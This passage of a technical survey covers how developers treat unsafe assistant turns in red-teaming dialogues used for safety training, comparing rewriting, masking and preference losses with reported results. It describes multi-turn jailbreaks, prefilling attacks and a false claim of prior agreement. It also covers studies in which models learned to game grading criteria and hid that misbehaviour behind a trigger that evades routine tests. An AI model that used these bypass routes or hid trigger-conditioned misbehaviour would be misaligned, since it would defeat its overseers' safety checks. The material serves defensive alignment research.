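Suppose the user's second message in the worked example is "Can you explain the second step in more detail?" Rewriting the unsafe turn as a refusal removes the steps. If the developer leaves the rest of the dialogue unchanged, the user asks about text that doesn't exist, and the assistant answers as though it did. The original refusal may also refer to missing text if it apologises for the earlier instructions.

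Training on such a dialogue could teach the model to accept a user's false account of the conversation. Users could then exploit this by pretending that the assistant has already agreed to help. In a better reply, the assistant would say that it never gave any steps, and then decline. The developer has to write that reply, because the original log won't contain it.

Meta's developers created a milder mismatch when they edited the instructions in the Llama 2 dialogues, so they set the loss on earlier turns to 0. Doing the same wouldn't fix this dialogue, because the model would still be trained on the final refusal, which responds to a conversation that no longer makes sense.

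Truncation deletes every message after the unsafe reply, so the new refusal has to fit only what came before it. This makes truncation the safest operation to automate, and it is the natural choice when the unsafe reply comes last.

Regeneration solves the problem by generating a new conversation from the refusal onward. A second language model usually has to simulate the user, who may give up, rephrase the request or object to the refusal. If the simulated user gives up more readily than real users, the data will under-represent persistent users. The new assistant replies need the same safety check as the old ones.

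Real users can provide coherent continuations if a safety filter replaces unsafe replies during the conversation. Xu and colleagues tested chatbots in which a separate classifier blocked unsafe replies. The system substituted a safe reply and added it to the history before the conversation continued. Logs from such a system contain users' actual reactions to the safe reply, so a developer could train on them without inventing the next message, although this method can't repair existing logs.

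Removing the unsafe exchange doesn't restore the text that later turns refer to, and can make its absence more damaging. The worked example would now open with a question about "the second step", which looks harmless on its own, followed by a refusal. With enough such examples, the model may learn to refuse vague but innocent questions. Removal works better when the conversation changes subject after the unsafe exchange, for instance when a user asks one harmful question between two unrelated coding tasks.

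### How much data cleaning discards

Dropping whole dialogues discards a lot of data when unsafe replies are common. Xu and colleagues collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogues by having crowdworkers provoke chatbots. The dataset contains 78,874 messages in 5,784 dialogues. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and the bots wrote a third of those. Since the bots wrote about half of all messages, roughly 27% of their replies are offensive.

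A full conversation had 14 messages, seven of them from the bot. If each bot reply independently had a 73% chance of being inoffensive, only about 11% of conversations (0.73^7) would contain no offensive replies. A developer who dropped every conversation with an offensive reply would then lose about 89% of them.

On the same assumption, replacing the first unsafe reply and ending the conversation there would leave an average of 3.3 target replies per conversation. Masking the unsafe replies, or removing their exchanges, would leave 5.1. Regeneration would give all seven, about 4.6 of them new.

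Offensive replies were not spread at random. Crowdworkers became better at provoking them as a conversation went on, probably because they learned the bot's weaknesses, so truncation would keep more than estimated. Some conversations also contain several unsafe replies and others none, so deletion would keep more than 11%, though it would still discard far more than the other treatments.

Deletion also loses data unevenly, because it removes exactly those dialogues in which a user bypassed the model's safeguards. Correct training answers matter most for the requests in these dialogues, and rewriting the unsafe turn keeps at least the first of these requests in each dialogue.

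### Deleting examples compared with replacing replies

Xu and colleagues also compared deletion with replacement directly. They trained their chatbots on about 1.5 billion Reddit examples, each a conversation and the reply that followed it. A classifier flagged offensive text. One filter deleted every example in which the classifier had flagged the conversation or the reply, which left 70% of the data. A second filter deleted everything by users with more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%.

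To replace unsafe replies, the researchers ran the classifier on the last message of the conversation and on the reply. In half of the examples where it flagged either one, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They discarded the other flagged examples so that changes of subject wouldn't make up too much of the training data.

They trained models of 400 million parameters on each version, then fine-tuned them on cleaner conversation data. The table shows how often a classifier flagged the models' replies to Reddit conversations.

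| Treatment of the pretraining data | Flagged replies after pretraining | Flagged replies after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | Not reported |
| Delete by author | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Delete by message | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Replace replies | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| Replace replies, and repeat this in fine-tuning | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Replacement did best after pretraining, but the model changed the subject so often that its replies matched normal conversation poorly. Ordinary fine-tuning then undid most of the protection, raising the share of flagged replies to 13.2%. That share fell to 0.2% only when the fine-tuning data also included changes of subject. With that mix, the model matched human replies about as well as the models trained on filtered data did.

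The last row has an advantage over the deletion rows because its fine-tuning data included extra examples of safe behaviour. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for continued training on safe replies than for replacing unsafe turns. A developer who rewrites unsafe turns and then fine-tunes on unrelated chat data could see the same reversal.

Human judges found a smaller benefit in a larger model of 2.7 billion parameters. On 180 conversations designed to provoke offensive replies, the share of acceptable replies rose from 55.0% to 75.6% when the researchers added replaced replies during fine-tuning. A separate safety classifier that checked each message at the time of use raised the share to 87.2% without changing the model.

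The wording of the replacement also affected how much crowdworkers liked talking to the model. They liked a model that changed the subject about as much as the original, but they preferred the original by 60% to 40% over a model that had learned a stock apology. The subject-changing model was also very cautious in coarser conversations. It changed the subject in 66.1% of Reddit conversations, compared with 0.2% of conversations that crowdworkers had written under instructions to avoid toxic language.

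Replacement in these experiments changed only the reply that the model learned to produce. Xu and colleagues kept the offensive message before it because a model trained without such language may copy it from the user. This was the most successful recipe, so it supports replacing unsafe replies with safe ones, but it doesn't show that the rest of the history should be clean.

### Writing the replacement

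A good refusal of a harmful request explains the problem and offers whatever help is safe. Changing the subject is cruder, but writing a good refusal by hand for every unsafe turn takes a lot of work. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a way to have the model write them.

The procedure starts with a model that follows instructions but may comply with harmful ones. The model answers a red-teaming prompt, then follows an instruction to identify ways in which its reply is harmful, unethical or illegal. In the paper's example, the model helps with breaking into someone's wifi, then points out that this invades the owner's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, it follows an instruction to rewrite the reply without the harmful content.

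The revised reply replaces the original. The new prompt-reply pair has the same format as the old one, so the developer can repeat the procedure. Each round uses a principle drawn at random from a written list, so successive critiques address different faults. No one has to label replies as harmful.

The researchers' impression from reading the outputs was that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, but some harmful content remained. A developer should check the revised replies before training on them, particularly when the original contained technical instructions that could remain after the tone changes.

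Another option is to have a different model write the refusals from scratch. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, at first had too few refusals because Mistral-7B-v0.1, the older model that produced many of its replies, often complied with harmful requests. Gemma-2-27B then wrote 5,200 new pairs of prompts and safe replies, with instructions to vary the answers among plain refusals, offers of other help, explanations of the likely consequences and other kinds. This variety reduces the risk that a model trained on the data learns one stock phrase, like the apology that Xu and colleagues' crowdworkers disliked.

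A replacement turn also has to fit the conversation before it. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generated refusals by giving a model the full history, the last user message and the unsafe answer, and asking for a reply that explains why the last message is harmful, declines to help and follows naturally from the earlier turns.

The writing model's instructions also included the harmful goal behind the conversation. The model in training must infer that goal from the dialogue. If the dialogue gives little sign of it, the refusal relies on information that the model in training doesn't have, and training on that refusal may encourage the model to refuse innocent requests that look similar. A developer could reduce this risk by having a second model judge, from the dialogue alone, whether the refusal seems justified.

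### Two datasets of rewritten dialogues

Two public datasets apply replacement to multi-turn conversations on a larger scale. Both come from automated red-teaming and leave the earlier turns unchanged.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) built the smaller dataset, SafeMTData, in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*. They produced 1,680 dialogues from 600 harmful instructions. They used a judge model to find the first harmful reply in each dialogue and inserted a refusal at that point. The replies before the refusal had therefore passed the judge, so any harmful ones left are those the judge missed.

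SFT on the rewritten dialogues reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmful compliance rate from 78.0% to 32.0%. Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful content, reduced it to 16.5% with the same data and to 28.0% with ordinary single-turn data. The multi-turn data helped, but the choice of training method had at least as large an effect.

These tests used the same red-teaming method that had generated the training dialogues. When Rahman and colleagues tested a SafeMTData-trained model with a different method, it complied in 91.8% of cases, compared with 21.4% for the original method. The model had learned to refuse one style of conversation much better than others.

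Their own dataset, XGuard-Train, is meant to be broader. It has 30,695 dialogues based on 10,000 harmful behaviours in 13 categories, with an average of 5.1 exchanges. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 supplied the assistant replies. When a conversation ended in full compliance, the researchers replaced the final answer with a refusal. Since the refusal is the last message, no later message can refer to the missing text.

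Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B on general chat data, alone or with one of the two safety datasets. They used about 14,000 dialogues from XGuard-Train. The table gives each model's harmful compliance rate, in percent, when attacked with the red-teaming method behind each dataset.

| Training data | Method behind SafeMTData | Method behind XGuard-Train | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat only | 21.4 | 79.2 | 50.3 |
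| With SafeMTData | 8.8 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| With XGuard-Train | 18.2 | 40.9 | 29.6 |

Each dataset helped most against the method that produced it. XGuard-Train had the better average mainly because it helped a lot on the harder test, where SafeMTData had almost no effect. Little can be inferred from either result about how the models would respond to a third method.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to interpret because the paper reports two compliance rates on the harder test after training on XGuard-Train. The text gives 22.6%, while the main table gives 52.2% and marks it as coming from a larger testing effort. The rate after training on general chat data alone is 80.5% in both places, with no such mark. The 22.6% is therefore probably the figure to compare with 80.5%, while the 52.2% suggests how much protection remains against a more persistent attacker.

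He, Wen and colleagues (2026) retested SafeMTData in *Not All Turns Matter*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and mixing in twice as much helpfulness data. Harmful compliance fell from 47–88% to 3–28% on three multi-turn tests, but rose from 3.9% to 9.0% on plain harmful requests in a single message. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. The helpfulness data may account for part of this. Rewriting a late turn also gives the model no practice at refusing the opening message, since these conversations tend to begin with harmless questions that the assistant answers.

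### How far back to rewrite

XGuard-Train's dialogue histories can still contain unsafe assistant replies, because the researchers replaced only the final answer. A grader scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Earlier replies that scored 4 can remain, even though a 4 on this scale means the reply includes clearly prohibited content.

A developer can keep replies that score 3 or 4 out of the training targets by computing loss only on the last turn, or can lower the threshold in SafeMTData's rule and cut the dialogue at the first such reply. The lower threshold would produce earlier refusals and shorter examples, but would also make the model refuse when the user's intention is less clear.

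Rewriting earlier replies along with the final harmful one may bring only a small gain. When He et al. also rewrote earlier risk-enabling replies, average harmful compliance in three multi-turn tests was 9.0%, compared with 9.6% without the earlier rewrites. Each test had 159 requests, so the difference is three conversations out of 477.

Their experiment didn't use cleaned histories either, because the earlier conversation stayed unchanged in the prompt. Each rewrite served as the preferred answer in preference training and the original reply as the rejected one, so the experiment tested whether extra corrections at earlier turns help. Testing clean histories would require training the same model twice on the same final refusals, once with the original earlier replies and once with rewritten ones. Neither SafeMTData nor XGuard-Train came with such a comparison.

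### Recasting harmful text before fine-tuning

A model may learn harmful material in pretraining, before it is fine-tuned on cleaned dialogues. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore rewrote harmful text in the pretraining data. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into a collection of dialogues called RefuseWeb. In each dialogue, a user makes a harmful request related to the passage, and the assistant declines, explains why and, where it can, suggests an alternative.

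This is the most extreme form of regeneration. The original passage needn't be a conversation, so the model writes both sides of the dialogue together, and no original message remains that could be inconsistent with the refusal. The researchers also replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or roles such as student and teacher, to add variety.

A language model rewrote potentially harmful text that contained information worth keeping, adding context and producing over 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture and the racism behind it to a child. Deleting the page would have removed the history along with the disturbing presentation. In fine-tuning data, a careful rewrite can likewise keep the useful background in an unsafe reply, which a bare refusal would lose.

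The complete programme reduced harmful compliance from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Scores on standard ability tests did not fall, but over-refusal rose modestly. Besides refusal dialogues, the programme included filtering, educational texts on ethics, and tags on harmful passages that help steer the model away from generating such text. The 30-point drop reflects all these measures combined, so a developer can't tell from it how much the refusal dialogues contributed.

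## Using the unsafe turn as an example to avoid

A log of a successful attack records the model's exact unsafe reply and the messages that led to it. Masking and rewriting both don't use this information. A developer can instead use the unsafe reply as a negative target, so that training lowers its probability.

Training on good replies lowers the probability of harmful ones only indirectly. Making one reply more likely must make others less likely, but nothing in the loss determines which ones. Using a harmful reply as a negative target adds a term that lowers its probability directly, and red-teaming supplies many such replies. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao et al., 2022) argues that some faults persist even with very large amounts of good training data, and that a relatively small amount of negative data can reduce them.

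The argument for using an unsafe reply as an example to avoid is strongest when the model being trained wrote it, because the reply is then one that this model is likely to produce. Another model's log may contain harmful text that the model being trained would never have produced.

### Unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced a loss on unwanted tokens to stop language models from repeating themselves. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, extended it to whole replies that people had labelled as bad, given the dialogue before them. Their bad replies were contradictions, but the formula works for harmful ones too. With $x$ for the conversation so far and $y^-$ for the unsafe reply, and leaving out optional weights, it is:

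$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{t} \log\big(1 - p_\theta(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})\big)$$

An unsafe token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to this loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds only 0.01. The penalty is therefore largest for harmful tokens the model is likely to write, and it shrinks as they become less likely. The developer multiplies this loss by a weight $\alpha$ and adds it to the ordinary loss on good replies. The good and bad replies don't have to answer the same message, so an unsafe turn needs no safe counterpart.

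The weakness is that the penalty does not direct the lost probability toward a refusal. Suppose that after a harmful request the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.5, "Certainly" 0.3 and "Sorry" 0.1. A penalty on "Sure" raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the score of "Certainly" rises three times as much as that of "Sorry". The model may learn to comply in different words unless other examples train it to refuse.

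### The CRINGE loss

Adolphs and colleagues compare each unwanted token with a specific alternative. At each position in the unsafe reply, their method samples a token from the model's own top predictions, leaving out the unwanted one. The loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \sum_t \log\big(1 + \exp(s^-_t - s^+_t)\big)$$

Here $s^-_t$ is the model's raw score for the unwanted token, before the scores become probabilities, and $s^+_t$ is the raw score for the sampled alternative. Training pushes $s^-_t$ below $s^+_t$. The researchers then used the trained model to generate new replies, labeled them safe or unsafe with a classifier, and trained again on the enlarged dataset.

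The researchers tested this on a 400-million-parameter chatbot that received toxic comments. A classifier judged 59.4% of the original model's replies safe, compared with 86.7% after unlikelihood training, 94.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after the repeated version. The same classifier had labelled the replies for the repeated training, which favours that result, although a different toxicity detector also gave good results. Ordinary conversation did not get worse, as measured by overlap with human replies. Some of the safe replies had little substance, such as one that expressed sympathy, asked about pets and mentioned having a cat.

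CRINGE relies on the model already being good enough to supply reasonable alternatives. This is more likely to hold for rude remarks than for harmful requests, where the second most likely opening may also begin a harmful answer. Preference training avoids the problem by supplying a complete safe reply.

### Preference training on a multi-turn dialogue

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the most widely used form of preference training without a separate reward model, known as DPO. Each example has a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. The loss is:

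$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. The constant $\beta$, which Rafailov and colleagues usually set to 0.1, scales the margin.

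In a multi-turn dialogue, $x$ is the whole conversation up to the final reply. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over that reply's tokens only, so the history adds no term of its own. Scoring the entire transcript would make no difference, because both versions share the same history and its terms cancel:

$$\log p_\theta(x, y^+) - \log p_\theta(x, y^-) = \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$$

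An unsafe turn in the history therefore automatically serves as context without being a training target, so there are no loss weights to set. As with masking, gradients still pass through it.

Rafailov and colleagues trained on 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming work, each ending in a pair of replies. Developers who run DPO on this data keep the unsafe turns in the histories as context, whether or not they mean to. Rafailov and colleagues did not test how those histories affect safety, since their dialogue test used only single-exchange conversations and measured helpfulness.

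Many developers run SFT on the preferred replies before DPO. If their tool trains on every assistant turn by default, SFT will train the model to imitate unsafe turns that DPO would not have trained on. A preferred reply is also only better than its alternative, so when both replies in a red-teaming pair are harmful, DPO trains the model to favour the less harmful one.

### Turning the unsafe reply into the rejected one

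If the developer uses the dialogue from the worked example as a single DPO example, the final refusal is the preferred reply and the unsafe turn is part of the context, so the unsafe turn is still not a negative target. To train against it, the developer has to create an example whose prompt ends at the first request and use the unsafe turn as the rejected reply.

| Example | Prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
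|---|---|---|---|
| First request | The harmful request | A new refusal | The original unsafe reply |
| Follow-up | The request, the unsafe reply and the follow-up | The original refusal | A new harmful reply |

The first example trains the model to refuse the opening request, which masking alone did not do. The second still trains it to refuse after a harmful turn. The first needs a new refusal, which the rewriting methods already described can produce. The second needs a new harmful reply, which can come from a copy of the model with its safety training removed. A developer who doesn't want to generate harmful text can instead use the follow-up for SFT with the unsafe turn masked.

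He et al. split dialogues this way on a larger scale. They made about 7,000 pairs from 4,464 successful attacks, using the full conversation before the rejected reply as the prompt for each pair. The rejected reply was harmful in 4,777 pairs, and in the other 2,248 it looked harmless but had helped the attack progress.

### Why DPO may not teach refusal

DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of two replies, even if the refusal becomes less probable. Suppose training raises the refusal's log-probability by 5 and lowers the unsafe reply's by 15. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin is 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. The loss would be the same if the refusal's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the unsafe reply's by 25. That reduction can come from any of the unsafe reply's 200 tokens. *TRACE* points out that suppressing a single token can widen the margin and leave the harmful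 text after it as likely as before, a weakness that prefilling attacks exploit.

The update also weakens as the margin $m$ grows. Its strength is proportional to $\sigma(-m)$, which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2, so the model soon stops learning the refusal even if the refusal is still unlikely.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, make this criticism and found evidence for it. After a harmful prefix, their DPO-trained model gave the tokens of the safe reply a lower probability than the original model did. Their alternative, DOOR, separates the two goals:

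$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, y^-_{<k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term trains the model on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. It raises the probability of the refusal, and its strength does not depend on the harmful reply's probability. The second term is negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the harmful reply relative to the reference model and weakens as that probability falls. A variant called W-DOOR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a preference-trained model with the reference model.

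The researchers built the pairs from single harmful requests and mixed in ordinary instruction data to preserve usefulness. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B as percentages. The multi-turn attack, Crescendo, moves gradually from harmless topics to a harmful request.

| Training | Compliance after harmful prefix | Compliance under GCG | Compliance under multi-turn attack | Over-refusal |
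|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| Refusals after harmful prefixes | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

DOOR differs from the row for harmful prefixes mainly in its negative term, so comparing the two roughly measures that term's effect. The negative term lowers compliance by 1.6 points after a harmful prefix, 5.0 under GCG and 2.2 under the multi-turn attack. Most of the protection against harmful prefixes comes from the refusals. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, adding the negative term raised compliance under the multi-turn attack from 50.5% to 52.5%, although W-DOOR lowered it to 34.7%.

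*TRACE* retested these methods in October 2026 on newer models, training them on 400 single-request pairs and testing them with seven multi-turn attacks. Across the attacks, Llama-3.1-8B complied on average in 59.9% of cases before training, 58.9% after DPO, 61.3% after DOOR and 59.3% after W-DOOR. W-DOOR helped more on Qwen-3.5-9B, where compliance fell from 56.4% to 49.9%, and on Gemma-3-1B, where it fell from 62.3% to 53.1%.

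Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weak multi-turn results may be due to a lack of multi-turn training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because *TRACE*'s own method does much better with the same single-request pairs. Still, several groups have tested the obvious remedy, which is to take the pairs from dialogues.

### Preference pairs from whole dialogues

*MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a search program that tries many continuations of a conversation and records how often each one leads to a harmful answer. It made preference pairs from the end of every successful attack and from earlier turns where attacks often went on to succeed, even if the reply at that turn was harmless. Each pair used the original reply as the rejected response and the model's own safer rewrite as the preferred one.

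On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance under the attack behind SafeMTData fell from 57.0% to 38.5% with standard DPO and to 14.5% with the turn-by-turn version. Under the researchers' own attack, it fell from 78.5% to 54.5% and 47.5% respectively. Llama-3-8B had less room for improvement because standard DPO had already cut compliance under the researchers' attack from 36.0% to 3.5%. The turn-by-turn version cut it to 1.5%, but the model's score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.96 to 6.71 out of 10.

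These results are more favourable to early correction than those of He and colleagues, who gained almost nothing from it. Rejecting such replies is also risky, because many users ask the same opening questions for good reasons.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, judge each reply by where the conversation goes next. A red-team model and a target model talk for up to five rounds. In the first iteration, when the target is still easy to attack, the researchers rewrite its harmful replies using a safety prompt. They then continue the conversation from both the original and the rewritten reply, and a reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. For a reply $r$ and an alternative $r'$ after the same history $s$, the loss is:

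$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTSA}} = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid s)}{p_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(r'\mid s)}{p_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right] - \big[R - R'\big]\right)^2$$

$R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two endings, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the model from the previous iteration, and $\eta$ sets the scale. The first bracket is the same kind of margin as in DPO, but it has a finite target. If one reply leads to a slightly better ending, the model learns to favour it slightly, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The history is again only context.

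Training ran for three iterations, each with 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts. The red-team model improved alongside the target model. The table shows the percentage of harmful compliance before and after training.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | Zephyr-7B, after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before | Llama-2-7B-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final red-team model | 74.5 | 23.5 | 50.5 | 24.0 |
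| CoSafe (multi-turn) | 41.2 | 18.8 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| BeaverTails (single requests) | 24.5 | 11.5 | 21.5 | 10.4 |

The gains carried over to attacks not used in training. Zephyr's compliance fell from 43.5% to 12.5% under the attack behind SafeMTData and from 57.5% to 19.5% under RedQueen, another multi-turn method. General ability barely changed. The paper is inconsistent on over-refusal: its results table shows a drop from 28.3% to 23.1% for Zephyr, but its text reports a 5.62% increase.

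Guo and colleagues also report that MTSA beat SFT and DPO on safety and helpfulness together. The version they highlight was trained on three iterations of fresh dialogues, which may explain part of the advantage. They estimate that the method processes about 20% more tokens than training on the last round alone, because it has to generate the continuations.

### Damage to fluent text

The best-known objection to negative targets is that they can make a model's output incoherent. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model simply to raise the log-probability of the preferred reply and lower that of the rejected one. On summarisation, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

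The baseline called "unlikelihood" minimises the log-probability of unsafe tokens, which isn't the loss that Welleck and colleagues defined under that name. Log-probability has no lower limit, so pushing a token from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.00000001 reduces the baseline's loss as much as pushing it from 1 to 0.0001. Training therefore goes on distorting the model long after the token has become too unlikely to matter. Welleck and colleagues' loss is already close to zero at 0.0001, and the gradients of DPO and NPO also shrink as training succeeds. Using the unlikelihood loss, Li and colleagues found that only very high penalty weights made their model worse at predicting human text, although they penalised repetition rather than harmful content.

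These limits reduce the damage but don't remove it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 53.6% to 47.8%, while DOOR lowered it to 50.4%. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes overfitting in safety training to models comprehending one reply in a pair better than the other. In the *TRACE* retest, however, that paper's corrected version of DPO stayed within about two points of ordinary DPO on average multi-turn compliance for all three smaller models.

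Penalizing a whole unsafe reply also penalizes harmless words, because most of the reply is ordinary language. In DPO, the developer can avoid penalizing a harmless opening by repeating it word for word in the preferred reply. The identical openings then cancel, as the shared history does. Like span-level masking, this suits a long, mostly useful reply but not the worked example, where the model should refuse from the first word.

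### Sensitivity to wrong labels

Masking a good reply by mistake only loses one example, whereas using it as a negative target trains the model away from good behaviour. DPO can amplify such errors. If a developer marks a good refusal as the rejected reply, the margin on that pair becomes negative as the other pairs make refusals more likely. At a margin of −2, the pair's weight in the update is 0.88, about seven times that of a correctly labelled pair at a margin of 2.

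Adolphs and colleagues accept that label quality limits their method and warn that some chatbot users give false feedback on purpose. They suggest analysing and cleaning the data before training. Zhao and colleagues checked their pairs by hand, and Guo and colleagues build pairs only from the highest- and lowest-scoring conversations, which leaves out borderline ones. The noisy labels in Anthropic's data suggest that red-teaming logs contain many borderline conversations. A developer who can't tell whether a reply is unsafe should mask it instead of training against it.

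## Does masking stop the model from imitating the turn?

Masking an unsafe reply doesn't directly change its probability, whereas using the reply as a negative target lowers it. A developer who masks an unsafe turn therefore relies on the model not learning the behaviour in some other way.

The cleanest test would be to train copies of one model on the same red-teaming dialogues, with the unsafe turns unmasked for one copy, masked for another and removed for a third. Comparing how often each copy complies with new harmful requests would show how much imitation masking prevents and how much remains. No published study appears to have made this comparison on multi-turn safety dialogues. Researchers have made similar comparisons on maths errors, software agents, toxic text and medical knowledge, and a few safety experiments come close.

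### What unmasked harmful replies teach

Harmful targets change a model quickly, as Qi and colleagues found with 100 examples, and the damage can spread beyond the subject of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar spread in a model trained on risky financial advice. When they marked the bad examples with a trigger, a feature that other examples lack, and mixed in general instruction data, the misalignment appeared only on prompts with the trigger.

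Developers usually mix harmful dialogues with far more good data. The main finding of Clarke and colleagues is that good data can strengthen the effect of the bad examples, not dilute it as developers might expect. In their bad examples, the assistant gamed the grading criterion on low-stakes tasks, under a system message that openly asked for this. The good examples were the model's own normal answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system message. Each training set had 970 examples in total.

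When tested with the system message from the bad examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of questions before training. Training on bad examples alone raised this to only 6.7%, but training on a mix of 20% bad and 80% clean examples raised it to 15.7%. With the ordinary system message, the model trained on the mix had a rate of only 4.5%, so a routine safety test would not have detected the problem. With a system message that resembled the one in the bad examples but had not appeared in training, its rate was 9.5%.

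The researchers explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can link the behaviour to either one. Linking it to the task takes a smaller change, and the behaviour then stays hidden in conversations that don't involve that task. Clean examples of the same task rule out this link and leave only the trigger. The strength of the resulting behaviour is:

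$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $L$ is the share of the unwanted trait that the model shows when the trigger is present, and $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples. The value $q$ measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500 for these constants, 5,000 bad examples give an $L$ of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 alongside 100,000 closely matched clean ones.

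Those numbers correspond to another experiment, in which the trait was answering in German and the trigger was a user called Michael. The share of German answers to Michael rose from 0% to 72% as the number of clean examples increased. The formula does not explain every result, since one model learned the trait from bad examples alone once it had about 50,000 of them.

Red-teaming dialogues also have features that ordinary chats lack, such as a hostile opening or a particular range of subjects. If a developer leaves unsafe turns unmasked among plenty of good data, the model could therefore misbehave mainly on prompts that resemble the red-teaming ones. This is an extrapolation, because Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built poisoned data. The risk is still a reason not to rely on dilution, and not to judge a batch of dialogues by training on that batch alone.

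### When mistakes in the training data do no harm

Training on errors doesn't always make a model repeat them. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on computer-generated maths problems. At the start of each solution step, they inserted a mistake with a fixed probability, called the retry rate. Each mistake named a quantity that the model could not yet calculate, and was followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

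Some models were trained on every token and others with the mistakes masked. All models saw the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data saw fewer problems. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent.

| Retry rate | Mistakes unmasked | Mistakes masked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 91.8 | Not applicable |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 |
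| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |

Training on mistakes with corrections helped a lot, and masking made almost no difference to accuracy. Models trained without masking also made few mistakes of their own. At a retry rate of 0.2, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 0.5, they went back two to four times, and masking reduced that number.

At a retry rate of 0.2, the correct step still comes first 80% of the time, so a model that picks the most likely continuation gets it right. Even at 0.5, a correct option can still be the most likely one because the mistakes are spread over many possibilities. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a step has two correct options and eight wrong ones, so each correct option has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%.

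Unsafe turns don't have this protection. Every dialogue in a collection of successful attacks contains compliance, and compliant replies tend to open with the same few phrases, so probability is concentrated on those openings. If we add enough plain refusals to outnumber compliant replies by four to one, the model will usually refuse, but a user who can ask repeatedly needs only one compliant reply. A refusal in the next turn also can't take back harmful instructions in the way that a correction can completely repair a maths solution. The experiment therefore gives little support for leaving unsafe turns unmasked.

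Ye and colleagues also tried adding the mistakes later, by fine-tuning models that had trained only on perfect solutions. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of extra parameters. Accuracy did not improve significantly, with or without the mask. Updating all the parameters worked, but took about as much training as training from scratch.

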